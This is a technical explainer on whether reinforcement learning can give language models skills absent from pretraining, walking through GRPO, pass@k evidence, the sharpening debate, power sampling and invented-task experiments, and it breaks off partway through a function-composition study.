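# Can reinforcement learning teach language models skills they did not learn in pretraining?

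## What the question asks and how reinforcement learning changes a language model

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, it draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute them. In reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of training, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure raises the probability of the kinds of attempts that earn a reward.

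Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised the score of its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A rise like that has two possible explanations. The model may have learned mathematics it could not do before, or it may already have been able to write correct solutions to most of those problems but did so only occasionally, and training made it do so nearly every time. The test score is the same either way. But if reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already write, then even very long training will not teach it skills that the earlier stages left out.

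### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first, takes most of the computing power, and provides most of the model's knowledge. The model processes a very large amount of text and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token, so the text itself supplies the right answers. The K2 Team (2026) trained the largest model in *K2-Horizon* on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, much of it machine-generated.

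Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. The K2 model's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted towards long documents, worked reasoning, code and transcripts of AI agents using tools.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. People can write the answers, but a stronger model now often does, in which case the training is called distillation.

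Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without example answers. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*. The model attempts a task, and a program checks whether the result is right. For mathematics, the program compares the final number with a known answer; for programming, it runs the code against a set of tests. This check provides a single bit of information for a whole attempt, whereas an example answer provides a target for each of its tokens, which may number in the thousands.

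The order of the stages varies. Lambert and colleagues put RLVR last, after SFT and a round of training on pairs of better and worse answers. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning to the pretrained model, because it hypothesized that human examples might narrow what the model tried. The K2 Team applied reinforcement learning to the mid-trained model separately for each of five kinds of task, merged the five resulting models into one, and then did SFT.

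"Base model" here has to mean the model just before the reinforcement learning in question, whatever training it had already received. In some of the best-known experiments, that included a good deal of training after pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used purely pretrained models for its mathematics comparisons, but one of its starting points for programming was a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1.

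"Pretraining" has also become a loose term. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put instruction data and written-out reasoning into their mid-training mix to prepare the model for later training. A behavior that seems to appear during reinforcement learning may therefore come from mid-training.

The later stages of training are small compared with pretraining. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in mid-training, and another 50 or 100 billion of long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a total of 45 billion tokens for the remaining stages, SFT and RLVR. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days through the end of the long-document stage and about nine days for the rest.

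### One step of GRPO

Most experiments in this field use one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt was likely to do. GRPO drops the second model and compares attempts with one another instead.

One step runs as follows. The model receives a prompt and produces a group of complete attempts, or rollouts. The checker scores each rollout, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each rollout:

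advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, weighting each rollout in proportion to the size of its advantage.

If one of eight rollouts on a hard problem is right, the rewards are a single 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.125. The standard deviation is √((0.875² + 7 × 0.125²) ÷ 8), or about 0.331. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.875 ÷ 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 ÷ 0.331, or about −0.38. Advantages within a group always sum to zero, so the seven negative advantages cancel the one positive advantage.

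For right-or-wrong rewards the arithmetic collapses into a simple rule, which *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) sets out: the advantage of a success is the square root of the number of failures divided by the number of successes. For a group of eight:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
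| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a successful attempt most strongly when it is the only one. This can help turn a rare solution into a common one, but it reinforces a lone success just as strongly when it came from luck.

Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely along with the rest. Comparison with the other rollouts in the group corrects this over time. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) worked out in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that GRPO favours a feature of the rollouts when it is more common in successes than in failures on the same prompt. A detour that is just as common in failures does not become more likely on average.

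DeepSeek's version of GRPO also limits how far the model changes in two ways. It caps how much a single update can increase the objective by changing a token's probability, and it adds a KL penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. Each step changes the probabilities only a little, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total.

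Now suppose all eight rollouts fail. Every reward equals the mean of 0, so all eight advantages are zero. Eight successes have the same effect. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states formally that such a prompt contributes zero gradient. The KL penalty may still change the model, but it carries no information about the task. The most common change to the formula, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, doesn't help either. With this change, used in a variant called Dr. GRPO, the lone success in the example would get +0.875 and each failure −0.125. But *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that a group without a single success contains no contrast between right and wrong for any such variant to use.

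Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this failure in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models for producing one exact sentence, the box-of-chocolates line from the film *Forrest Gump*, and varied how likely the sentence was before training. A 7-billion-parameter model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time showed no progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned to do so. Copies first trained to avoid the sentence never produced it, so they received no reward and learned nothing. These results came from an all-or-nothing reward; giving partial credit for near misses changed the outcome.

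A failed group shows only that the model failed one prompt at one point in training, though. The other prompts in the batch keep changing the model, so it may solve a problem for the first time at step 2,000 after failing every attempt at step 100. A model that starts with no successes may therefore still learn the task, but any help has to come from outside that prompt.

### pass@k

Accuracy on a single attempt rises whether a model gains a new ability or uses an old one more reliably, so it cannot distinguish the two. Researchers therefore let the model try each problem many times and measure pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts.

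The measure comes from programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the paper's 164 test problems on the first attempt, and 77.5% at least once in 100 attempts. The gap consists of problems the model could solve but usually didn't. Success rates varied widely between problems, and three examples in the paper had rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt.

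If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt therefore has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99^256).

| Chance per attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
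| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 92% | ~100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

In practice, p is unknown. Chen and colleagues took n samples per problem (they used 200), counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that k samples picked at random from the n would include at least one correct one. That chance is 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Substituting the observed success rate, c ÷ n, for p in the simpler formula gives a biased estimate.

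The first column of the table also applies to GRPO with groups of eight. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the algorithm can learn from about one group in thirteen, and at 0.01% that falls to about one in 1,250.

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. If it does, the trained model should solve problems that the base model misses even at large k. They found instead that as k grew, the base models caught up with the trained models and then overtook them. The test has some weaknesses that apply whatever its result.

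A model can get the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of hitting a given answer at least once in 1,024 tries. To account for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning by hand. In one set of school mathematics problems, they checked 25 very hard ones that the base model had answered correctly at least once, and found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing is much less of a concern on programming tasks, because a random program hardly ever passes a full set of tests.

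The answer also depends on k, the number of attempts the model gets. Given enough attempts, even random typing would produce every proof, so "the model can do it" has to mean that it can within a practical number of attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) uses the term "effective support" for whether a complete correct solution is likely enough to appear in a feasible number of samples. This depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. For instance, Yue and colleagues discarded the least likely tokens at each step, so a solution that needed one of those tokens could never appear, however large k was.

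Small values of k are hard to interpret for the same reason. While the K2 Team trained their model for office-type work, its success rate per attempt on the training prompts rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and the share of prompts solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. As the team says, most of the gain was better reliability. They take the second rise as a sign that the range of solvable tasks also grew, which may be true. But a task with a 1% success rate goes unsolved in 32 attempts nearly three times out of four, so some of the prompts that looked impossible at the start may only have had a low success rate.

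### Four things that "absent from pretraining" can mean

People who argue about whether reinforcement learning adds something new often have different kinds of absence in mind.

A model may lack a fact, such as the melting point of a compound first made after the training text was collected. It cannot work out the exact number by reasoning, and a right-or-wrong check does not reveal it, so the model would have to guess the number and have the guess confirmed. That can work for a yes-or-no question, where half of all guesses are right, but hardly for a four-digit number. The K2 Team's results fit this account. On a test of factual recall, accuracy was 23.5% before reinforcement learning and 23.8% after it, while the score for not making up answers rose from 15.1 to 20.8. The training was aimed at following instructions and declining to answer when unsure, not at teaching facts, so these results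 are weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning could teach facts if someone tried.

A language model may lack a primitive skill, which is a single operation used to build longer solutions. Qu invented two such skills that act on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, so 41976 becomes 19764. G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 41976 becomes 71976. Qu trained three small language models on F alone, and they got F right every time but never got G right.

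**A missing composition.** In this case, the model can perform each operation but cannot chain them. For example, applying G, then F, then G to 41976 gives 71976, then 19767, then 49767. Qu trained copies of the same three models on both F and G until they could perform either one almost perfectly, but never showed them a chain that combined the two. Each model then made 64 attempts at each of 150 new problems with chains of two to four operations. None of the three produced a correct solution.

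A strategy that seems new after reinforcement learning may have been present before it, but very rare. DeepSeek noticed that R1-Zero, partway through training, began to interrupt its own solutions with the word "wait" and go back over earlier steps, and the company says this behavior emerged from reinforcement learning. But people also write this way in forum threads and rough working, and Yue and colleagues saw reflective passages in correct solutions by base models, though not DeepSeek's, that had had no reinforcement learning. Someone who reads only ten solutions will probably miss a habit that appears in one out of several hundred.

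There is no sharp boundary between these cases. A language model gives almost any string of tokens some probability above zero, and as Qu points out, no finite number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. A composition that a model would produce once in ten million attempts is in principle a rare strategy, but it is effectively missing for anyone with a realistic computing budget.

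### Why the cleanest experiments use invented tasks

The obvious way to check whether a skill was absent from pretraining is to search the pretraining text, but usually only the developer can do this. Ettinger and colleagues observe that, before their own release, all the leading open work on RLVR had used models whose pretraining or mid-training data was secret. They warn that if test questions have leaked into the training text, a model can improve on the test as much under random rewards as under true ones, and the experimenter may credit the algorithm with gains that come from memorization. They therefore published everything, along with a set of reinforcement-learning problems from which they had removed whatever overlapped with the earlier training text.

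Even when training data is public, it is hard to tell which skills it demonstrates. The K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of training data, which a computer can search for a given sentence or for near copies of a test question. But a computer cannot list every passage that demonstrates a way of reasoning, because a way of reasoning has no fixed wording. The same method may appear in a physics solution, a chess commentary and a bug report that have no phrases in common. Abdulsalam and colleagues write that when a trained model does something new, it is usually unclear whether the base model lacked the behaviour or merely made it unlikely, or whether the pretraining data already contained it.

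The researchers made up a small grammar of rules for rewriting strings of letters, for example that "dff" may become "b", and pretrained a model from scratch only on chains of single rule applications. They therefore know exactly what the model has seen, and a program can classify each step the model writes as a plain rule, a valid shortcut or a mistake. Suppose the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a". A model that goes from "bae" to "a" in one move has combined two rules, and no such move occurred in its pretraining data. Qu's digit operations serve the same purpose, although Qu started from ordinary pretrained models and controlled only what they learned about F and G.

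Studies in which researchers know which skills were absent from pretraining use small models and toy tasks built from a short list of known operations, whereas real mathematics has no agreed list of primitive skills. Large-model studies use realistic tasks, but researchers don't know what the models learned in pretraining. Much of the disagreement comes from people weighing these two kinds of evidence differently.

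Researchers have taken three positions on whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model new skills. Yue and colleagues hold that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as currently practised, is sharpening, meaning that it raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce and adds no new ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues hold that it can build new skills by combining primitive operations into procedures that the base model would practically never produce. Qu holds that the question has no general answer, because what reinforcement learning does depends on which primitive skills and complete solutions the base model already has.

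## The view that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable

When DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024, it found that reinforcement learning raised its model's accuracy on a single attempt but did little to raise the share of problems the model could solve at least once in many attempts. A year later, Yue and colleagues tested this systematically across open models, and their comparison remains the main evidence that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable.

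### The crossing curves

For mathematics, they compared five base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family: general models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. The fifth was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The six tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the 2024 AIME. They also tested two models trained on programming, and trained a Qwen vision model on geometry problems with diagrams. Each base model got the same prompts and sampling settings as its trained version. The base models got no worked examples to imitate, which if anything put them at a disadvantage.

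In all three areas, the trained models solved more problems than the base models when given one attempt at each, in some cases by nearly 30% on AIME problems. The base models matched them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then solved more. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart with 128 attempts per problem.

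They also followed one model through training. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and set aside 821 similar problems for testing. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
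| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

People usually quote this run for its rise in pass@1 from 26.1 to 42.5 and its fall in pass@256 between steps 150 and 450. Over those steps, accuracy on the held-out problems rose by only 3.2 points. At 128 problems per step, the model had gone through the 2,000-problem training set about 29 times by the end, so much of the later gain was probably specific to those problems. The run shows clearly that long training on a small set narrows what a model can solve, but it is weaker evidence about long training on a large and varied set.

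On some tests, the crossing also came at a higher k than the headline result suggests. Yue and colleagues trained the same base model with six different algorithms and tested all six versions on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems from outside the training data. At k = 256, all six still scored slightly higher than the base model, with 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. These differences of one to six problems are hardly an expansion of ability, but they don't show a loss either.

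### Whether the base model could have written the same solutions

Two models with equal pass@k could still solve different problems. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a run of about 50 problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

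Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model might have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME problems, they drew 16 answers from each model and computed their perplexity under the base model. The trained model's answers had low perplexity, in the same range as the base model's most typical answers. The researchers concluded that the base model's distribution already contained the reasoning.

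Two problems are weak evidence for that conclusion, and averaging over tokens makes the evidence weaker. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.9 to 990 tokens of a 1,000-token solution and 0.001 to the other ten. The solution's perplexity is about 1.19, lower than the 1.25 it would have if every token had a probability of 0.8. If those ten tokens express the key ideas and the rest are routine wording, the base model would practically never find the solution, yet the perplexity test would rate it as typical.

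The hand checks are better evidence because they test whether the base model produced any sound reasoning. Of 25 very hard school problems, 24 passed. The researchers also checked AIME problems, after removing those that the base model could sometimes answer without writing any reasoning. They read every correct attempt on the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one sound solution on five of six problems, excluding a seventh that the researchers could not judge, and the trained model had one on four of six. Lucky guesses were about as common in both models in this tiny sample.

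Distillation can raise a 7-billion-parameter model's curve at large k, so the model's size isn't what stops reinforcement learning from doing so. DeepSeek had trained the mathematical Qwen model on solutions by its much larger model R1, and the resulting model beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues measured. They take this to mean that distillation brings in reasoning patterns from outside, whereas reinforcement learning uses only the model's own attempts. That seems right for the student model, but it leaves open where R1, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning, got its patterns.

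*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison using two copies of the same mathematical Qwen model. One copy got supervised fine-tuning and the other got reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the DAPO copy solved 40.8% and the fine-tuned copy 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned copy solved 66.9%, the starting model 63.2% and the DAPO copy 55.2%.

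### Getting the gain out of the base model

If reinforcement learning selects among ways of answering that a model learned in pretraining, its results should depend on the pretraining data. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own models, so they knew what the data contained. The models had 150 million and 1 billion parameters, and the data combined a general mathematics corpus with question-and-answer datasets in varying proportions. After reinforcement learning, a model answered almost entirely in one of the ways it had learned from the mixture. This is sharpening, though in models far smaller than those in practical use.

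The view also predicts that a better way of sampling from the base model could produce the same gain without any training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using what they call the power distribution. If the base model gives a complete answer y the probability p(y), the power distribution gives it a probability proportional to p(y)^α, with α greater than 1. Answers that were already likely become more likely, and the method does not use the checker.

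Power sampling takes account of the complete answers each token can lead to, whereas lowering the temperature favours the most likely token at each step. Suppose an answer can begin with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4), and that A has ten equally likely continuations while B has only one. Each complete answer that starts with A then has a probability of 0.06, while the single answer that starts with B has a probability of 0.4. With a temperature that raises each token's probability to the fourth power, the model picks A about 84% of the time. Power sampling instead raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, and the model picks B more than 99% of the time.

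Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because that would require summing over every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting the answer from some point onward and accepting or rejecting each new version according to its probability. They found that single answers obtained this way were about as accurate as those of a model trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes more accurate. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler for the same distribution that runs 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's and matched or beat it in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

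These results make a strong case that base models have more ability than ordinary sampling reveals. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 for three base models, between 18% and 27% of what reinforcement learning added. But on harder problems, from AIME, it brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The test used one configuration and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, so a better sampler might do more.

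The main experiment tested which of the trained model's choices matter. It used Qwen3-4B-Base, a version of that model trained with GRPO, and 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. In one condition, both models computed their most probable next token at every step. Where the two tokens matched, the base model wrote the next token in its usual way. Where they differed, at about 4% of positions, the trained model supplied its token instead.

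| How the answer was written | pass@1 | Share of the RL gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | – |
| Power sampling at likely decision points | 9.84% | none |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two models differed | 14.74% | 51% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever they differed | 18.44% | 90.5% |
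| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

Much of this evidence fits the sharpening view. The opening word "Alright" contains no mathematics, so if it recovers a third of the gain, the base model must already have had that part of the ability. The base model also wrote about 96% of the tokens in the hybrid answers, including most of the algebra.

But the benefit of the other 4% was hard to get from the base model. Using its own top choices at the same positions recovered only slightly more than half the gain. Simple imitation did worse still. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy to 4.48%. In successful hybrid answers to problems the base model had failed 16 times, Zhang and colleagues found that about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were pause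 words and the like. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power distribution also differs from the base model mainly at a sparse set of uncertain decision points. So the base model's uncertainty shows roughly where the important choices are, and reinforcement learning improves those choices.

The 4% may include tokens the base model could have chosen itself, since a token that is not its first choice may be a close second. But answers in the hybrid condition averaged 6,217 tokens, so a typical answer contained roughly 250 borrowed ones. If only twenty of those were essential and the base model chose each correctly half the time, it would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts. Making each correct choice modestly more likely can therefore produce what is, for practical purposes, a new solution.

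The experiments also distinguish two claims that are both called sharpening. The first is that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on the answers that were already most likely. Power sampling does exactly that, so its failure on AIME counts against this claim. The second, weaker claim is that training raises the probability of correct answers the base model could already give, however unlikely they were. Yue and colleagues need only the second claim, which the AIME result does not contradict.

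### The argument that what is never sampled cannot be learned

Wu and colleagues give the weaker claim a theoretical footing. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In reinforcement learning of this kind, the model learns only from attempts that it generates itself.
2. If the base model gives a correct solution zero probability, the solution never appears among those attempts.
3. A solution that never appears never earns a reward, so no update raises its probability.
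4. Every correct solution that the trained model can produce is therefore one that the base model could produce, and with unlimited attempts the trained model cannot solve more problems.

No real language model gives a solution a probability of exactly zero, so Wu and colleagues replace zero with a small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. A solution with a probability below that threshold is unlikely to appear in training.

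However, a solution that is unlikely on any one attempt can still turn up during training. In the 450-step run described above, the model made about 230 attempts at each training problem. A solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have turned up on about 2% of such problems. With 2,000 such problems, that would mean about 45 lone successes, and GRPO reinforces a success most strongly when it is the only one in its group of attempts.

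They also prove that, in this case, if training keeps the model within a KL divergence of δ from the base model, the probability of any very rare solution stays below roughly √(2δ) plus some smaller terms. This bound is loose. It allows a probability of about 14% when δ is 0.01, and any probability when δ is 0.5 or more. Many recent training recipes, including the one Yue and colleagues used for this run, leave out the KL penalty.

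The more serious gap is in step 3, which assumes that only a solution's own reward can change its probability. A neural network uses the same parameters to answer all problems, so an update after a success on one problem also changes the probabilities of solutions to others.

Reinforcement learning does improve accuracy on problems that never produced a reward. In the same 450-step run, accuracy on the 821 held-out problems, none of which had ever produced a reward, rose from 10.2% to 28.3%. Zhao and colleagues found that training on the school problems in GSM8K also improved results on the harder competition problems in MATH and, to a lesser extent, on AIME. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports gains on unseen AIME problems within the first 20 training steps.

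It is unclear how far this spillover extends. All of these gains could come from problems the base model already solved occasionally. Wen and colleagues looked separately at training questions that the base model had failed 64 times in a row, and accuracy on those rose too. But a model with a 1% chance of solving a question will fail it 64 times in a row more often than not, so the base model could probably already solve many of these questions occasionally.

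Spillover could still let a model solve problems that its base model almost never solves. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each right 30% of the time, so it completes the solution about six times in a million attempts. If easier problems use the same steps, training on them could raise each step's reliability to 90%, and the model would then complete the full solution in about 35% of attempts. It would solve a problem on which it might never have received a reward, even though training only made each step more reliable. The rival view's composition experiments test this idea, and curricula, which order tasks from easy to hard, are meant to exploit it.

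The reply fails when the model has no success on related tasks to build on. In the *Forrest Gump* experiment by Clay and colleagues, only one sentence earned a reward, so no easier task could make that sentence more likely. The argument that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce what a model never samples therefore holds for an isolated skill like this, but it gives little reason to expect a fixed limit in mathematics, where problems share most of their steps.

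Shared parameters also help explain the losses at large k, which sharpening alone does not. Wu and colleagues prove that if training only shifted probability from wrong answers to right ones, separately for each problem, pass@k could not fall for any k. So when the base model overtakes the trained model, training must have made some problems harder while making others easier.

They counted such gains and losses for several pairs of models, with up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and 2,048 per question in other subjects. Skywork-OR1-7B, which was trained from one of DeepSeek's distilled models, gained 26 of 3,404 questions and lost 86. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, trained from the same distilled model, gained 28 and lost 56. Losses outnumbered gains in every pair, but both were small compared with the roughly 2,700 questions that each model solved both before and after training. Some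 of the apparent changes are noise, because a question that a model fails 8,192 times may still have a success rate as high as 1 in 2,700.

### Objections to pass@k as a measure

Critics of the sharpening view say that pass@k counts the base model's lucky guesses as successes. Wen and colleagues replaced it with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both the right answer and sound reasoning. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a trained model that Yue and colleagues had also tested. The base model caught up again on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data had been collected.

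They also explain why a reward based only on the final answer can improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, attempts with sound reasoning get a positive advantage on average. The reasoning improves slowly. On easy training questions, accuracy came close to 100% while a substantial share of the correct answers still came from flawed reasoning.

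Three things limit this objection. First, the stricter measure showed little difference on MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition set, and no improvement on Minerva. Second, a model with only 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts by hand, but it could still have overrated the base model by approving flawed solutions, or underrated it by rejecting sound but untidy ones. Third, lucky guesses are rare in programming, yet the curves of Yue and colleagues crossed there too. Guessing probably explains part of why the base model catches up on AIME, but little of why it does so in programming.

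A different objection is that pass@k at large k depends on variety as much as ability. Suppose reinforcement learning taught a model better reasoning but also made its attempts more alike. Its 256 attempts would then amount to far fewer independent tries, and a weaker but more varied model could beat it. Trained models do become less varied. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of the final answers across 32 attempts at the same question, and it was lower after training in every pair of models they tested. For DAPO-Qwen-32B, entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61 while average accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3%.

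Yue and colleagues had already checked whether the trained model did worse than the base model at large k because its output was less random. They raised its temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, and it still did worse. But a higher temperature adds randomness at every step, including those where only one token is right, so it may not restore the useful kind of variety.

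The hybrid of Zhang and colleagues does so more selectively, and its results favour the objection. It took the trained model's token only where the two models differed. At 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained model. Choosing at random between the two models for each whole answer, in a proportion that gave the same accuracy at one attempt, yielded only 61.5%. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own score at 256 attempts suggested, although that score would usually be taken to mean that reinforcement learning had added nothing to what the model could solve. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short. Zhang and colleagues add that these results do not prove that reinforcement learning created solutions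 the base model could not reach.

Finally, the 450-step run was small. It involved about 460,000 attempts, all on the same 2,000 problems, while DeepSeek used more than ten times as many attempts to train R1-Zero in early 2025. Defenders of the sharpening view can answer that coverage kept falling as training went on, so there was no sign that more training would raise it. Wu and colleagues also saw coverage fall when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps. Its pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems dropped from 88.0% to 79.7%.

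However, a trend over a few hundred steps on one kind of problem is a poor guide to longer and broader training. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, and they left open whether larger runs could eventually overtake the base model. They limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration, larger scale or repeated interaction with an environment might change the outcome. ProRL reports that longer training on more varied tasks did change it.

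## The view that reinforcement learning builds new skills

Reinforcement learning produced superhuman board game players without pretraining years before language models learned to reason through it. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with random parameters and no information about a game beyond its rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

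AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The program plays against itself. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore many continuations and produces better move probabilities than the network's own. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search, and its estimate towards the actual result. The improved network makes later searches better too.

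In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. AlphaZero trained without human games, but during training it came to play all twelve of the most common human openings.

AlphaZero is evidence against the argument that a model cannot learn what it never samples. A network choosing at random among 30 legal moves at each turn would play one particular sequence of 40 strong moves about once in 10^59 games. AlphaZero still learned to play strong sequences, because slightly better moves won slightly more often and each round of training built on the last.

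This kind of progress is harder for language models than for AlphaZero. They choose among about 100,000 tokens at each step, and GRPO has no search procedure to improve on the model's own choices. Rewards are also scarcer. A decisive game produces a winner even when both players are weak, but a weak model that tries a hard proof eight times usually fails on every attempt.

The biggest difference between AlphaZero and language models is pretraining, which Yue and colleagues call a double-edged sword. It lets a language model make sensible attempts in a space too large for random search, but an attempt far from the model's typical output is usually nonsense and gets no reward. AlphaZero's skills were also narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero therefore shows that reinforcement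 learning can create skills, but experiments on language models are needed to establish whether it does so in them.

### Composing invented functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine operations it already knew. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of characters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16 so that the model could not guess what a function did.

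In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw the definition of a function and worked out its output for a given string. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. This taught the model to apply each function from its name alone.

In the second stage, the model practised on pairs of functions, still without definitions. It got a reward if the final string was right, and it saw no example solutions. Suppose g removes vowels, f collapses repeated neighbouring letters, and the problem is f(g("banana")). Applying g gives "bnn", and f then turns that into "bn". A model that applies only g answers "bnn" and gets no reward. The same happens if it applies f first, because f leaves "banana" unchanged and g then gives "bnn".

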